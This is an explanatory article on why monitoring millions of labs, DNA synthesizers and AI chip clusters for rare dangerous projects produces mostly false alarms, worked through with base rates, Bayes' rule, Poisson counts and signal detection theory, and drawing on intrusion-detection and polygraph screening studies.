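# False alarms and base rates in monitoring millions of small labs and devices for rare dangerous projects

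## What would be monitored, and how rare is the thing being looked for?

A small group might work on a dangerous pathogen in an ordinary-looking biology lab, make parts for a nuclear weapon in a workshop, or train a powerful AI system on undeclared computers. Researchers have proposed monitoring the places where such work could happen and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Almost all of those places are harmless. Hospitals, universities, companies and hobbyists use the same equipment for ordinary purposes, and a monitoring system would have to pick out the few dangerous users, if there are any. How well it can do that depends heavily on how many places and machines there are to check and how many of them hide something.

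### Why watch every place?

The case for very wide monitoring is easiest to see with AI. A training run is the long computation in which an AI system acquires its abilities, and several groups have drafted international agreements that would ban or license the largest runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight such proposals and started from the principle that any place with enough computing power to break the agreement has to be under control. Otherwise inspectors see only the computers people choose to show them, and a violator can use others.

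How small a project must be monitored depends on the thresholds an agreement sets. Four of the eight proposals name a threshold. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while two others would set the ban at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Monitoring or licensing would begin well below the ban. One proposal would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which fit in two standard servers. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip that also serves as a unit of computing power (the H100-equivalent). Koopmanschap and Barten expect pressure to lower such thresholds over time, because better algorithms need less computing for the same result and better hardware fits more computing into a smaller space.

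In biology, a similar worry concerns benchtop DNA synthesizers. Nearly all synthetic DNA comes from companies that make it to order, and many of them voluntarily check who is buying and what the sequence is. Namdeo and Ameneiros (2026), in *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, put the number of firms that sell, resell or distribute custom DNA at over 700. A benchtop synthesizer lets a lab print its own DNA instead of ordering it. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the device fits on a kitchen counter. Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023), in *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, recommend that makers vet every buyer, keep verifying users after the sale, and screen every fragment, where feasible by having the device report each sequence before printing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes much further, suggesting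 that the world may have to consider real-time surveillance of everyone if mass destruction becomes easy enough.

These schemes differ in their monitored unit, which is the thing a system checks and can raise an alarm about. It may be a site, a room, a machine or a chip. The choice matters because the world contains a few thousand units of one kind and tens of millions of another.

### How many harmless units are there?

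Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are the best-counted group, but even their counts differ. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 (BSL-4) the highest level of containment. A level-3 lab (BSL-3) has double-door entry, filtered air and a pressure below that of the rooms around it. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 3,515 BSL-3 labs in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States, and 110 BSL-4 labs in 34 countries. No comprehensive international registry exists to check these numbers against. The paper also gives two lower counts of BSL-4 labs, 43 from the World Health Organization and 69 from a 2023 academic survey. Definitions may explain part of the gap between 43 and 69, but they cannot explain the count of 110. Koblentz (2023), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives,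 included planned and unfinished labs in the 69 and said that the same count had been 59 two years earlier.

The labs in a single country can also be hard to count. Garbuglia and colleagues recount that, for 2008, the US Government Accountability Office reported five BSL-4 labs in the United States, while the Federation of American Scientists listed twelve, including three under construction and two unconfirmed.

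*Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for BSL-3 labs through scientific papers because there was no full list of them. According to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, that 2022 survey found labs in 57 countries and may have missed some. The later figure of 149 countries suggests that it missed many. This method can't find a lab that publishes nothing, and people with something to hide would presumably not publish.

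A watch list of the few thousand high-containment labs would be manageable but probably the wrong one, because containment protects staff and neighbors, and someone working in secret might do without it. The relevant population therefore includes ordinary biology labs, and no worldwide census of those appears to exist. Two researchers, Sulkin and Pike, sent a questionnaire about laboratory infections to roughly 5,000 labs as early as 1949, and biology has grown enormously since. A guess at today's total is anywhere from hundreds of thousands to more than a million, depending on whether hospital testing labs and teaching labs are counted.

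Benchtop synthesizers are probably much scarcer, though there also seems to be no public figure for how many are in use. Older models, which use a chemical process, have been on sale for decades, and their makers cannot see what customers print. Newer models use enzymes and are easier to run. Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 30 experts but still found the extent of the market unclear. Most of the experts expected the machines to stay mainly in well-resourced labs. Price is one reason, as *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the think tank Institute for Progress, lists one enzyme-based model at $292,000.

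What the machines can make matters as well as how many there are. In 2023 and 2024 they could reliably make DNA only up to somewhere between 120 and 200 bases (the letters of the DNA code) long, whereas most viral genomes have 10,000 to 200,000. IFP worked with professional forecasters to estimate how many machines able to make 1,000 base pairs would be sold worldwide by 2030. Their central estimate was 92, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 17 to 297. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that benchtop devices can now assemble pieces several thousand base pairs long, but assembly can mean joining short strands that the user has ordered from a company, which could screen the order. If the forecast is even roughly right, someone could track each advanced machine, but not each of the older ones already in use.

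AI chips are at the other end of the scale. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, cite 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced most of them to an owner, though not necessarily to a building. Dividing the chips into groups of 16, the lowest proposed monitoring threshold, would give about 1.26 million groups. A large share of the chips sit in very large clusters, so the real number of sites is far lower. The 1.26 million figure is also only a rough ceiling because some of these chips are more powerful than an H100 and others less.

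Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. The first range is probably too low because it omits company-owned and Chinese data centers. Both ranges also leave out buildings that aren't labeled as data centers. The United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers, and a steady load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among them.

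Public lists do not include clusters this small. Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps a dataset of large AI computing clusters, but it includes systems built after 2024 only if they are equivalent to at least 1,000 H100s, which excludes a room with 16 or even 500 chips.

Consumer graphics cards, the kind people buy for video games, are surely the largest population and the least counted. No public count of the cards in use seems to exist, but gamers have been buying them for decades, so the total must be well above the number of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude these cards and leave open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement, though they expect new training methods that tolerate slow connections between computers to make the cards more useful.

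### How many dangerous projects are there?

The base rate is the share of monitored units that contain a dangerous project. Harmless units are hard to count, and dangerous ones are much harder because the people who run them try to stay hidden.

Dangerous projects of this kind have existed before. IFP names the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda among the groups that wanted large-scale destruction, and says several such actors attempted or seriously considered biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo later released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years after signing the 1972 treaty that bans them.

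It is hard to estimate a rate from the confirmed cases. They include only projects that came to light, for instance through an attack or a defector, and nobody knows how many others failed quietly or stayed secret. They are also few and spread over decades, and most date from a time when the equipment and skills were rarer. We can infer little from a state program with thousands of employees about how often three people in a rented lab try something similar. For AI there is no record of violations, because no treaty limiting training runs is in force.

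One can also start from the number of people capable of such a project. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's estimate that about 30,000 people in 2022 had the skills to follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus. If one in 1,000 of them had a secret project, there would be 30 projects. If one in 100,000 did, the expected number would be 0.3, so there would most likely be none. Both fractions are made up, and I know of no evidence that would settle which is closer to the truth.

 

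The 30,000 figure could rise. The same work describes how cheaper DNA and AI assistance could help more people overcome the barriers, although Carter and colleagues stress that obtaining DNA is only one step and that turning it into a working pathogen takes several harder ones.

For these reasons, a range is more honest and more useful than a single number. Someone who says "about ten projects" may believe that the true number is close to ten, or that there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of a hundred, which also averages ten. On the second view, every alarm is probably false, but there is still a small chance of something terrible. These two beliefs could justify quite different monitoring systems. As long as dangerous projects are rare, the share of alarms that are real is also almost proportional to the number of projects, so an error in the estimated number produces a similar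 percentage error in the estimated share.

The base rate also depends on what is monitored. Ten hidden projects would give a rate of about one in 350 among the 3,515 known BSL-3 labs, but one in 100,000 among a million labs of every kind. The rate would also change once monitoring began, because some people would give up and others would move their work to unmonitored places.

### Four possible outcomes

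An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to define. Suppose a system checks each of one million labs once a year and either raises an alarm or does not, and ten of the labs hide a dangerous project. Neither the million nor the ten is an estimate. A million is a convenient number between the count of data centers and the count of AI chips, and ten is just a small number. A reader who thinks ten is too high or too low can use one or a hundred instead, which changes the base rate from one in 100,000 to one in a million or one in 10,000.

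Each check can end in four ways, and the letters in the table stand for the number of labs in each group.

| Illustration: one million labs | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | *a* (project detected) | *b* (project missed) | 10 |
| Harmless | *c* (false alarm) | *d* (rightly left alone) | 999,990 |
| Total | *a* + *c* | *b* + *d* | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all labs that are dangerous, (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), here 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001%. The detection rate is the share of dangerous labs that trigger an alarm, *a* / (*a* + *b*). If eight of the ten trigger an alarm, the detection rate is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless labs that trigger an alarm, *c* / (*c* + *d*). Alarm precision is the share of alarms that come from dangerous labs, *a* / (*a* + *c*), and is the most useful of these figures to an inspector responding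 to an alarm.

A false-alarm rate of 1% means that one in every hundred of the 999,990 harmless labs sets off an alarm. People often confuse this rate with the share of alarms that are false.

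## Why do most alarms point at innocent labs even when the test is accurate?

Most alarms point at innocent labs because harmless labs vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that ten of a million labs are dangerous, and that the system detects 99% of dangerous labs and raises a false alarm at 1% of harmless ones, which most people would call an accurate test. On average, 9.9 of the ten dangerous labs trigger an alarm, and so do about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. Alarm precision, the share of alarms that point at dangerous labs, is therefore 9.9 divided by roughly 10,010, or about 0.1%, so an inspector who responds to one of these alarms has about a one in 1,000 chance of finding a hidden project.

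Most alarms point at innocent labs even though the test works exactly as specified, because it wrongly flags one percent of innocent labs, and these outnumber the dangerous labs by about 100,000 to one.

### Odds before and after an alarm

This calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a lab is dangerous are the number of dangerous labs divided by the number of harmless ones. Before any alarm, the odds are 10 to 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000. Among the labs that trigger an alarm, they are *a* to *c* in the earlier table.

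Since *a* is the detection rate times the number of dangerous labs, and *c* is the false-alarm rate times the number of harmless ones, dividing *a* by *c* gives:

*a* / *c* = (detection rate / false-alarm rate) × (dangerous labs / harmless labs)

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an alarm counts as evidence. The second is the odds before the alarm. In words:

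odds after the alarm = likelihood ratio × odds before the alarm

A test with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has a likelihood ratio of 99. Multiplying odds of 1 to 100,000 by 99 gives odds of about 1 to 1,010, or 0.1% as before.

Turing (2015) called this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which he wrote during the Second World War. In his made-up example, one man in five dies of heart failure, two in three of those men die in bed, and one in four of all other men die in bed. Out of 300 men, 60 die of heart failure, 40 of them in bed, and 60 of the other 240 die in bed. If we know only that a man died in bed, the odds that heart failure killed him are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Those odds are higher than the 1 to 4 we started with, but heart failure is still the less likely cause because it was uncommon to begin with.

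Writing the rule this way separates the test's quality from the target's rarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis is can still agree on how strongly it predicts the evidence. This helps because nobody knows how many hidden projects exist. Engineers could estimate a likelihood ratio by running the system on ordinary labs and on mock projects, and people with different views of the base rate could all use the result.

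The same entry distinguishes the evidence that one new fact adds from the total evidence for a hypothesis, and attributes the base-rate fallacy to confusing the two. An alarm that multiplies the odds by 99 adds a lot of evidence, but the total can still be weak if the odds started at 1 to 100,000.

The absence of an alarm is much more reliable than an alarm. The test raises no alarm for 1% of dangerous labs and 99% of harmless ones, so the absence of an alarm divides the odds that a lab is dangerous by 99, to about 1 in 9.9 million. But the test adds little reassurance, because a lab picked at random was already 99.999% likely to be harmless. Because dangerous labs are so rare, overall accuracy is also a poor way to judge such a system. The system in the illustration classifies 99% of labs correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% correctly and find none of the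 dangerous projects.

Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how police used face recognition in Cardiff, Wales, during the 2017 Champions League final. The software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 as possible matches for persons of interest, but 2,297 of those matches were wrong. That is a precision of 7% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. The false-alarm rate was slightly worse than in the illustration, but precision was far better because the targets were more common. The 173 correct matches alone amount to about one fan in 1,000. The detection rate can't be worked out from these figures because they leave out wanted people the software missed.

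### How rare would false alarms have to be?

For half of all alarms to be real, there must be only as many false alarms as detected projects. With 9.9 detected projects, that means 9.9 false alarms among 999,990 harmless labs, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. This is roughly the base rate, and a thousand times lower than the original test's 1%. For 90% of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 900,000.

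If there were one project among the million labs instead of ten, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 1,000,000 for half of the alarms to be correct. With 100 projects, a rate of about 1 in 10,000 would be enough. The table uses a detection rate of 99% throughout.

| Illustration: false-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision with 1 project | Precision with 10 projects | Precision with 100 projects |
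|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Improving the detection rate raises precision much less than lowering the false-alarm rate does. If the system detected only half of the dangerous labs, precision at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Raising detection from 50% to 100% can at most double the share of alarms that are real, whereas the false-alarm rate can in principle fall by a factor of a thousand or more. Detection still matters because every undetected project goes ahead. A stricter alarm usually lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and how strict to make it depends partly on how many alarms inspectors have time to investigate.

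It would also be hard to show that a system had reached such a low false-alarm rate. Someone who tested 1,000 harmless labs and saw no false alarms would have learned only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 300. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 checks of labs they knew were harmless, with no false alarms.

A low false-alarm rate also makes the number of alarms useful for estimating how many projects exist. The person in the previous section sees a 90% chance of no projects and a 10% chance of a hundred. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, that person would expect about 10 alarms in the first case and about 109 in the second, so counting the alarms would leave little doubt about which case was true. At a rate of 1 in 100, the two cases would produce about 10,000 and 10,100 alarms. Chance alone moves the total up or down by about 100,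 so the count would barely help to tell the cases apart.

Checking a smaller group in which dangerous projects are more common also raises precision. Doctors do this when they test patients who already have symptoms. If all ten projects were in the 3,515 known BSL-3 labs, the original test with its 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 22%. If only one of the ten were there, precision would be under 3%, and the system would never check the labs with the other nine. Narrowing the search therefore helps only to the extent that there is good reason to believe the projects are in the smaller group.

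### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

Computer security has had this problem for decades. Intrusion detection systems search computer logs or network traffic for signs of an attack. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that these systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognize attacks.

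Axelsson imagined a small network with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, producing about a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so two in every 100,000 records belonged to an attack, twice the base rate in the illustration. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% would reduce that share to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Treating every ten records as one event, he calculated that the security officer would then face 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

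He doubted that anyone would keep responding to such a system. There were no experiments on security staff, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. As he read them, most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false.

Axelsson compared his requirement, 70% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, with published test results. Systems that flagged any unusual behavior had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some systems that looked for known patterns of attack came close to the target, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defense research agency. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the systems. A system that monitors for hidden labs could have the same problem, because it would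 have few past projects to learn from and the next one might look different.

The arithmetic holds for any rare target. The claim that real systems fall short is less certain, because it rested on a handful of tests and on a base rate that Axelsson called subjective. He wrote that proving such systems could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to newer detectors. It cautions that the arithmetic does not give one acceptable false-alarm rate for every use, and that rates measured on a benchmark may not hold in a working system.

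Axelsson also pointed out that a system's false-alarm rate depends on how much data counts as one check, and he had simply chosen ten records. The rate in the illustration is 1% per lab per year. If the system instead made an independent check every day, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless lab would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. Anyone comparing two monitoring systems needs to know what unit and period their false-alarm rates refer to.

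*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper, proposes handling false alarms with "waiting-time policies", under which staff neither act on every signal nor ignore them all. Waiting is more useful on a computer network, where an intruder may soon set off another signal, than in a scheme that checks each lab once a year.

### Can many weak signs add up to a strong one?

A single reading, such as a lab's electricity use, is unlikely to have a likelihood ratio anywhere near 100,000. Combining many readings can help, because the likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply. Seventeen independent signs that each doubled the odds that a lab is dangerous would together multiply those odds by about 131,000, enough to make a lab that showed all seventeen more likely dangerous than not.

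In practice a system might just count the signs and raise an alarm when there are enough of them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that intuition about this kind of rule can be badly wrong. Its example is a system that monitors people through 1,000 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether someone visited a particular place. Each indicator has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person by coincidence, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches.

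An innocent person matches 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 indicators on average, and 15 matches is only three times that. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators, chosen in advance, is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵. But any 15 of the 1,000 satisfy the rule, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose them.

To find how often an innocent person reaches 15, Pollanen used the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly *j* matches is

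e^(−λ) × λ^*j* / *j*!

With λ = 5, the chance of 15 or more matches is 0.0226%. In a city of one million innocent people, that comes to about 226 false alerts.

By the standards of the earlier table, 226 false alerts per million is quite good, but the number rises sharply if the system's owners add data without changing the rule. If they double the data to 2,000 indicators of the same kind, an innocent person has 10 matches on average, and the same Poisson calculation gives about 83,500 false alerts per million, roughly 370 times as many.

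Pollanen's model rests on several assumptions:

- There are many indicators, and each one rarely matches by chance.
- The indicators are independent of each other in the basic model, and one person's matches do not affect another's.
- Every indicator has the same chance of matching, although he shows that the result barely changes if the chances differ, as long as they all stay small and have the same total.
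- The threshold stays fixed.
- Everyone in the population is innocent.

Because of the last assumption, he does not model how well the system detects real targets. When he discusses precision, he mostly treats the detection rate as given. He suggests a simple formula for how that rate might fall as the threshold rises, but does not work out how many matches a real target would have.

His conclusions are stronger than these assumptions support. He writes that beyond a critical scale, neither changing the threshold nor improving the algorithm can prevent failure. But he counts a system as unreliable once it is nearly certain to produce at least one false alert, and a system that found ten dangerous labs along with a few false alerts would be extremely useful. His forecasts of how long a system can last also depend on the fixed threshold. In one example, a border system starts with 100 indicators,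 adds 50% more each year and always flags people who reach five matches. After about four years the average innocent traveler has five matches, but an operator would surely notice the problem and raise the threshold well before then.

Under Pollanen's own formulas, a threshold kept at three times the average number of chance matches rises from 15 to 30 when the indicators double from 1,000 to 2,000. The expected number of false alerts then falls from 226 per million to about 0.25 per million. He accepts that adjusting thresholds could extend a system's life, but argues that they would have to grow exponentially if the data did, and would eventually become too high for meaningful detection. Whether that happens depends on how many matches the real targets have, which he leaves out.

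### When does more data help?

Suppose each useful indicator matches a harmless lab 0.5% of the time, as in Pollanen's example, and a dangerous lab 1.5% of the time, a figure invented for this illustration. A useless indicator matches both kinds of lab 0.5% of the time. The table applies the Poisson formula to the million labs and the ten projects hidden among them.

| Illustration: indicators | Matches needed for an alarm | Projects detected, of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
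|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 useful | 15 | 5.3 | 226 | 2.3% |
| 2,000 useful | 15 | 10.0 | 83,500 | 0.01% |
| 2,000 useful | 24 | 8.9 | 120 | 6.9% |
| 2,000 useful | 30 | 5.2 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 1,000 useful and 1,000 useless | 24 | 2.1 | 120 | 1.7% |

With twice as many useful indicators and the same threshold, the system detects almost every project, but false alarms far outnumber the real detections. With a threshold of 24, the larger system detects more projects than the original and raises fewer false alarms. With a threshold of 30, it detects about as many projects as the original, and almost every alarm is real.

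In the last row, the extra 1,000 indicators cannot separate dangerous labs from harmless ones. They add coincidences to every lab's count, so the operator has to raise the threshold, which excludes most of the dangerous labs. This system does worse than the original, which had half the data. More data therefore helps if the new indicators match dangerous labs more often than harmless ones and the operator resets the threshold accordingly.

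The 95% in the table is much too optimistic for a real system because it assumes that all 2,000 indicators are independent. In real labs, one harmless event can set off many of them together. A lab that moves to a new building may buy equipment, use more electricity and receive unusual deliveries in the same month. Such links don't change the average number of matches, but they make the very high counts that trigger alarms more common. Pollanen estimates that a year of daily observations of someone's movements may contain only about as much information as six independent ones if habits persist for around a month. He describes this method as a rough guide rather than a proof.

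Pollanen also tried a counting rule on public census data for 30,162 people, using 15 indicators such as self-employment, long working hours and foreign birth. At thresholds of four to seven matches, the rule flagged 1.1 to 1.6 times as many people as the Poisson formula predicted, and at eight matches it flagged slightly fewer. The false alerts fell unevenly on different groups. The formula's errors were fairly small, but many of the indicators were common (almost half the people were married) and the thresholds were low, so the test is weak evidence about a system that relies on extremely rare combinations. The data also contained no real targets, and Pollanen had no records from a working surveillance system to check his predictions against.

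With a million ordinary labs to observe, the operators of a monitoring system could learn how often each indicator matches by chance and which indicators tend to match together. They would have very few confirmed dangerous projects to study, so the match rate for those projects, 1.5% in the illustration, would be harder to estimate. People running a hidden project could also lower that rate if they found out which purchases or power readings counted against them. If they got it down to 0.5%, their lab would have no more matches than any other.

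## How many alarms can inspectors handle, and what do they miss as a result?

An alarm is useful only if someone finds out whether it is real. An investigation might be a five-minute look at a computer log or a week-long visit to a laboratory, and any agency can do only a limited number of them. If a system raises more alarms than its inspectors can investigate, some of the alarms they never reach may be real. The operator can prevent the backlog by requiring stronger evidence before the system raises an alarm, but the system will then miss more dangerous projects.

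### How a budget sets the false-alarm rate

Investigation capacity is the number of alarms that inspectors can investigate in a year. Call it *C*, and call the number of monitored units *N*. Almost all units are harmless, so the number of alarms is roughly *N* times the false-alarm rate. Setting this equal to *C* gives the highest false-alarm rate that the inspectors can keep up with:

affordable false-alarm rate ≈ *C* / *N*

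Suppose inspectors can handle 20,000 investigations a year. If each of the hypothetical one million labs is checked once a year, the highest false alarm rate they can handle is 2%. If the system monitored single machines instead of whole labs, the same inspectors might have to cover 100 million units, and the maximum rate would fall to 0.02%, or one false alarm per 5,000 harmless units. Checking each of the million labs every month instead of once a year would lower the maximum to 0.17% per check.

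The workload is the number of cases, *C*, times the hours each one takes. If each case takes 15 minutes, 20,000 cases take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time inspectors. If each takes 40 hours, they take 800,000 hours, the work of about 500 inspectors at 1,600 hours a year. Halving the time per case therefore doubles the false-alarm rate that the same staff can handle. Keeping the rate at 2% for 100 million units would mean two million investigations a year, which would take 50,000 inspectors at 40 hours per case.

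### What a stricter alarm misses

Signal detection theory describes how many dangerous projects a stricter alarm would miss. Suppose the system combines all its data on a lab into one suspicion score. Dangerous labs score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The operator picks a threshold, and every lab that scores above it triggers an alarm.

Signal separation, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average scores of dangerous and harmless labs, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If both groups follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread, then

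detection rate = Φ(d′ − *z*)

Here *z* is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless labs. It is set so that the share of harmless labs above it is the share inspectors can handle. Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below the point *x* standard deviations above its average.

Suppose d′ = 3, meaning that the average dangerous lab scores 3 standard deviations above the average harmless one. If inspectors can handle a false-alarm rate of 2%, the threshold is 2.05 standard deviations above the harmless average, because 2% of values in a normal distribution lie above that point. This is 0.95 standard deviations below the dangerous average, so the detection rate is Φ(0.95), or about 83%. With 100 million units, inspectors can handle a false-alarm rate of only 0.02%, which raises the threshold to 3.54. The average dangerous unit is now below the threshold,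 and the detection rate falls to Φ(−0.54), or about 29%.

| Illustration: units monitored | Affordable false-alarm rate | Threshold *z* | Detected if d′ = 2 | Detected if d′ = 3 | Detected if d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 2.05 | 48% | 83% | 97% |
| 10 million | 0.2% | 2.88 | 19% | 55% | 87% |
| 100 million | 0.02% | 3.54 | 6% | 29% | 68% |

With ten hidden projects and d′ = 3, inspectors would find about eight among the million labs, after roughly 2,400 investigations for each project found. Among 100 million units, they would find about three, after 6,800 investigations each.

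Raising the threshold is still much better than leaving it alone and investigating as many alarms as inspectors have time for. If the threshold for the 100 million units stayed at 2.05, the system would raise two million alarms a year. Inspectors who picked 20,000 of these at random would find less than 1% of the projects.

Hiring more inspectors raises detection, but each extra inspector raises it by less than the one before. For the million labs, doubling capacity to 40,000 investigations would raise detection from 83% to 89%. Reaching 95% would take about 88,000 investigations, and reaching 99% would take about 250,000, a quarter of the labs. Raising d′ from 3 to 4 would bring detection to 97% with the original 20,000 investigations.

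An ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots a detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A better detector has a higher curve, and an agency's budget determines which point on that curve the agency can use.

### Is a separation of 3 realistic?

A d′ of 3 is a generous assumption. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, collected published d′ values to compare with airline passenger screening. Most were between 1 and 2, and few were 3 or more. Eyewitnesses identifying a face scored 0.8, tornado forecasts 1.0, experts reading cervical cancer tests 1.6, and a common blood test for prostate cancer 2.0. They calculated that at a d′ of 1, holding either false alarms or misses to 10% means accepting a rate of about 60% for the other, and holding either to 1% means accepting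 about 90%. The test in the previous section, with 99% detection and 1% false alarms, would need a d′ of about 4.7.

These values mostly describe single tests, and a monitoring system could combine several. Under the same model, the squares of the d′ values add up when signals are independent, so nine independent signals with a d′ of 1 would have a combined d′ of 3. But signals from real labs would overlap, so reaching 3 would take more than nine. The table also keeps d′ fixed as the number of units grows, although smaller units may give off weaker signals.

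The model's other assumption, that harmless and dangerous units vary equally, fails in at least one well-studied case. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) gave 31 professional airport screeners 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. The screeners judged some images normally and others under instructions to flag bags more readily. Under the equal-variance model, d′ should have stayed the same, because the screeners' ability had not changed, but it fell when they flagged more bags. In a second experiment, 124 screeners also rated their confidence. The results fitted a model in which the evidence from dangerous bags varied about twice as much as the evidence from harmless ones, probably because some prohibited items are much easier to recognize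 than others.

Hidden projects could easily differ in the same way. Suppose the average dangerous lab still scores three standard deviations above the average harmless one, measured by the spread among harmless labs, but dangerous labs' scores vary twice as much. Detection would then be about 68% among one million units and 39% among 100 million, instead of 83% and 29%. It falls less steeply because some projects stand out enough to trigger even a very strict alarm, while others look too ordinary to trigger even a lenient one.

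The bell curve may also be wrong at the extremes. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% depends entirely on the most unusual harmless units, and there may be more of those than the curve predicts. If one harmless unit in 1,000 had extreme readings, there would be 100,000 of them among 100 million, five times what the inspectors could investigate. The 29% is therefore much less certain than the 83%.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

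The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to lie detectors. The US Department of Energy was using polygraphs to look for spies among staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories and elsewhere. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and calculated the results for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
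|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

Both rows describe the same test, with a d′ of about 1.8. An agency that can investigate only about 40 people would have to use the stricter threshold and would miss eight of the ten spies. To catch eight instead, it would have to investigate 1,606 employees, almost a sixth of the workforce.

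The example assumed that the polygraph is more accurate than it is. The National Research Council used an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The median in the laboratory data it reviewed was 0.86. Under the normal model, an index of 0.86 would lower the number of spies who fail from eight to about seven at the lenient threshold, and from two to about one at the strict threshold.

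Even 0.86 is probably too high an estimate of accuracy in real screening. All 57 studies that the Council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, in which the people tested knew exactly what they were lying about. Screeners ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets, and a trained spy may know how to manipulate the readings.

The Council concluded that the polygraph offered an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It still thought the tests might deter spies or lead people to confess, because those effects depend on what people believe about the polygraph. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department later cut its screening program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. At the lenient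 threshold's 16% false-alarm rate, the cut would reduce the number of loyal employees who fail from at least 3,200 to at most 400.

### How many analysts would one network need?

Monitoring a computer network creates far more checks than any employer has the staff to do. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, estimated how many people it would take to investigate every false alarm from one intrusion detection tool. He started with a network that received 2.5 terabytes of data a day, a figure from 2011. At about 870 bytes per packet (the small unit networks send data in), that is almost 120 million packets an hour.

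Erbacher used a false alarm rate of 0.37% of packets, which was good by the standards of published research on tools that look for unusual behavior. At that rate, the tool would raise about 442,700 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alarms an hour, so the network would need 36,892 analysts on duty at all times, or 147,568 to cover four shifts.

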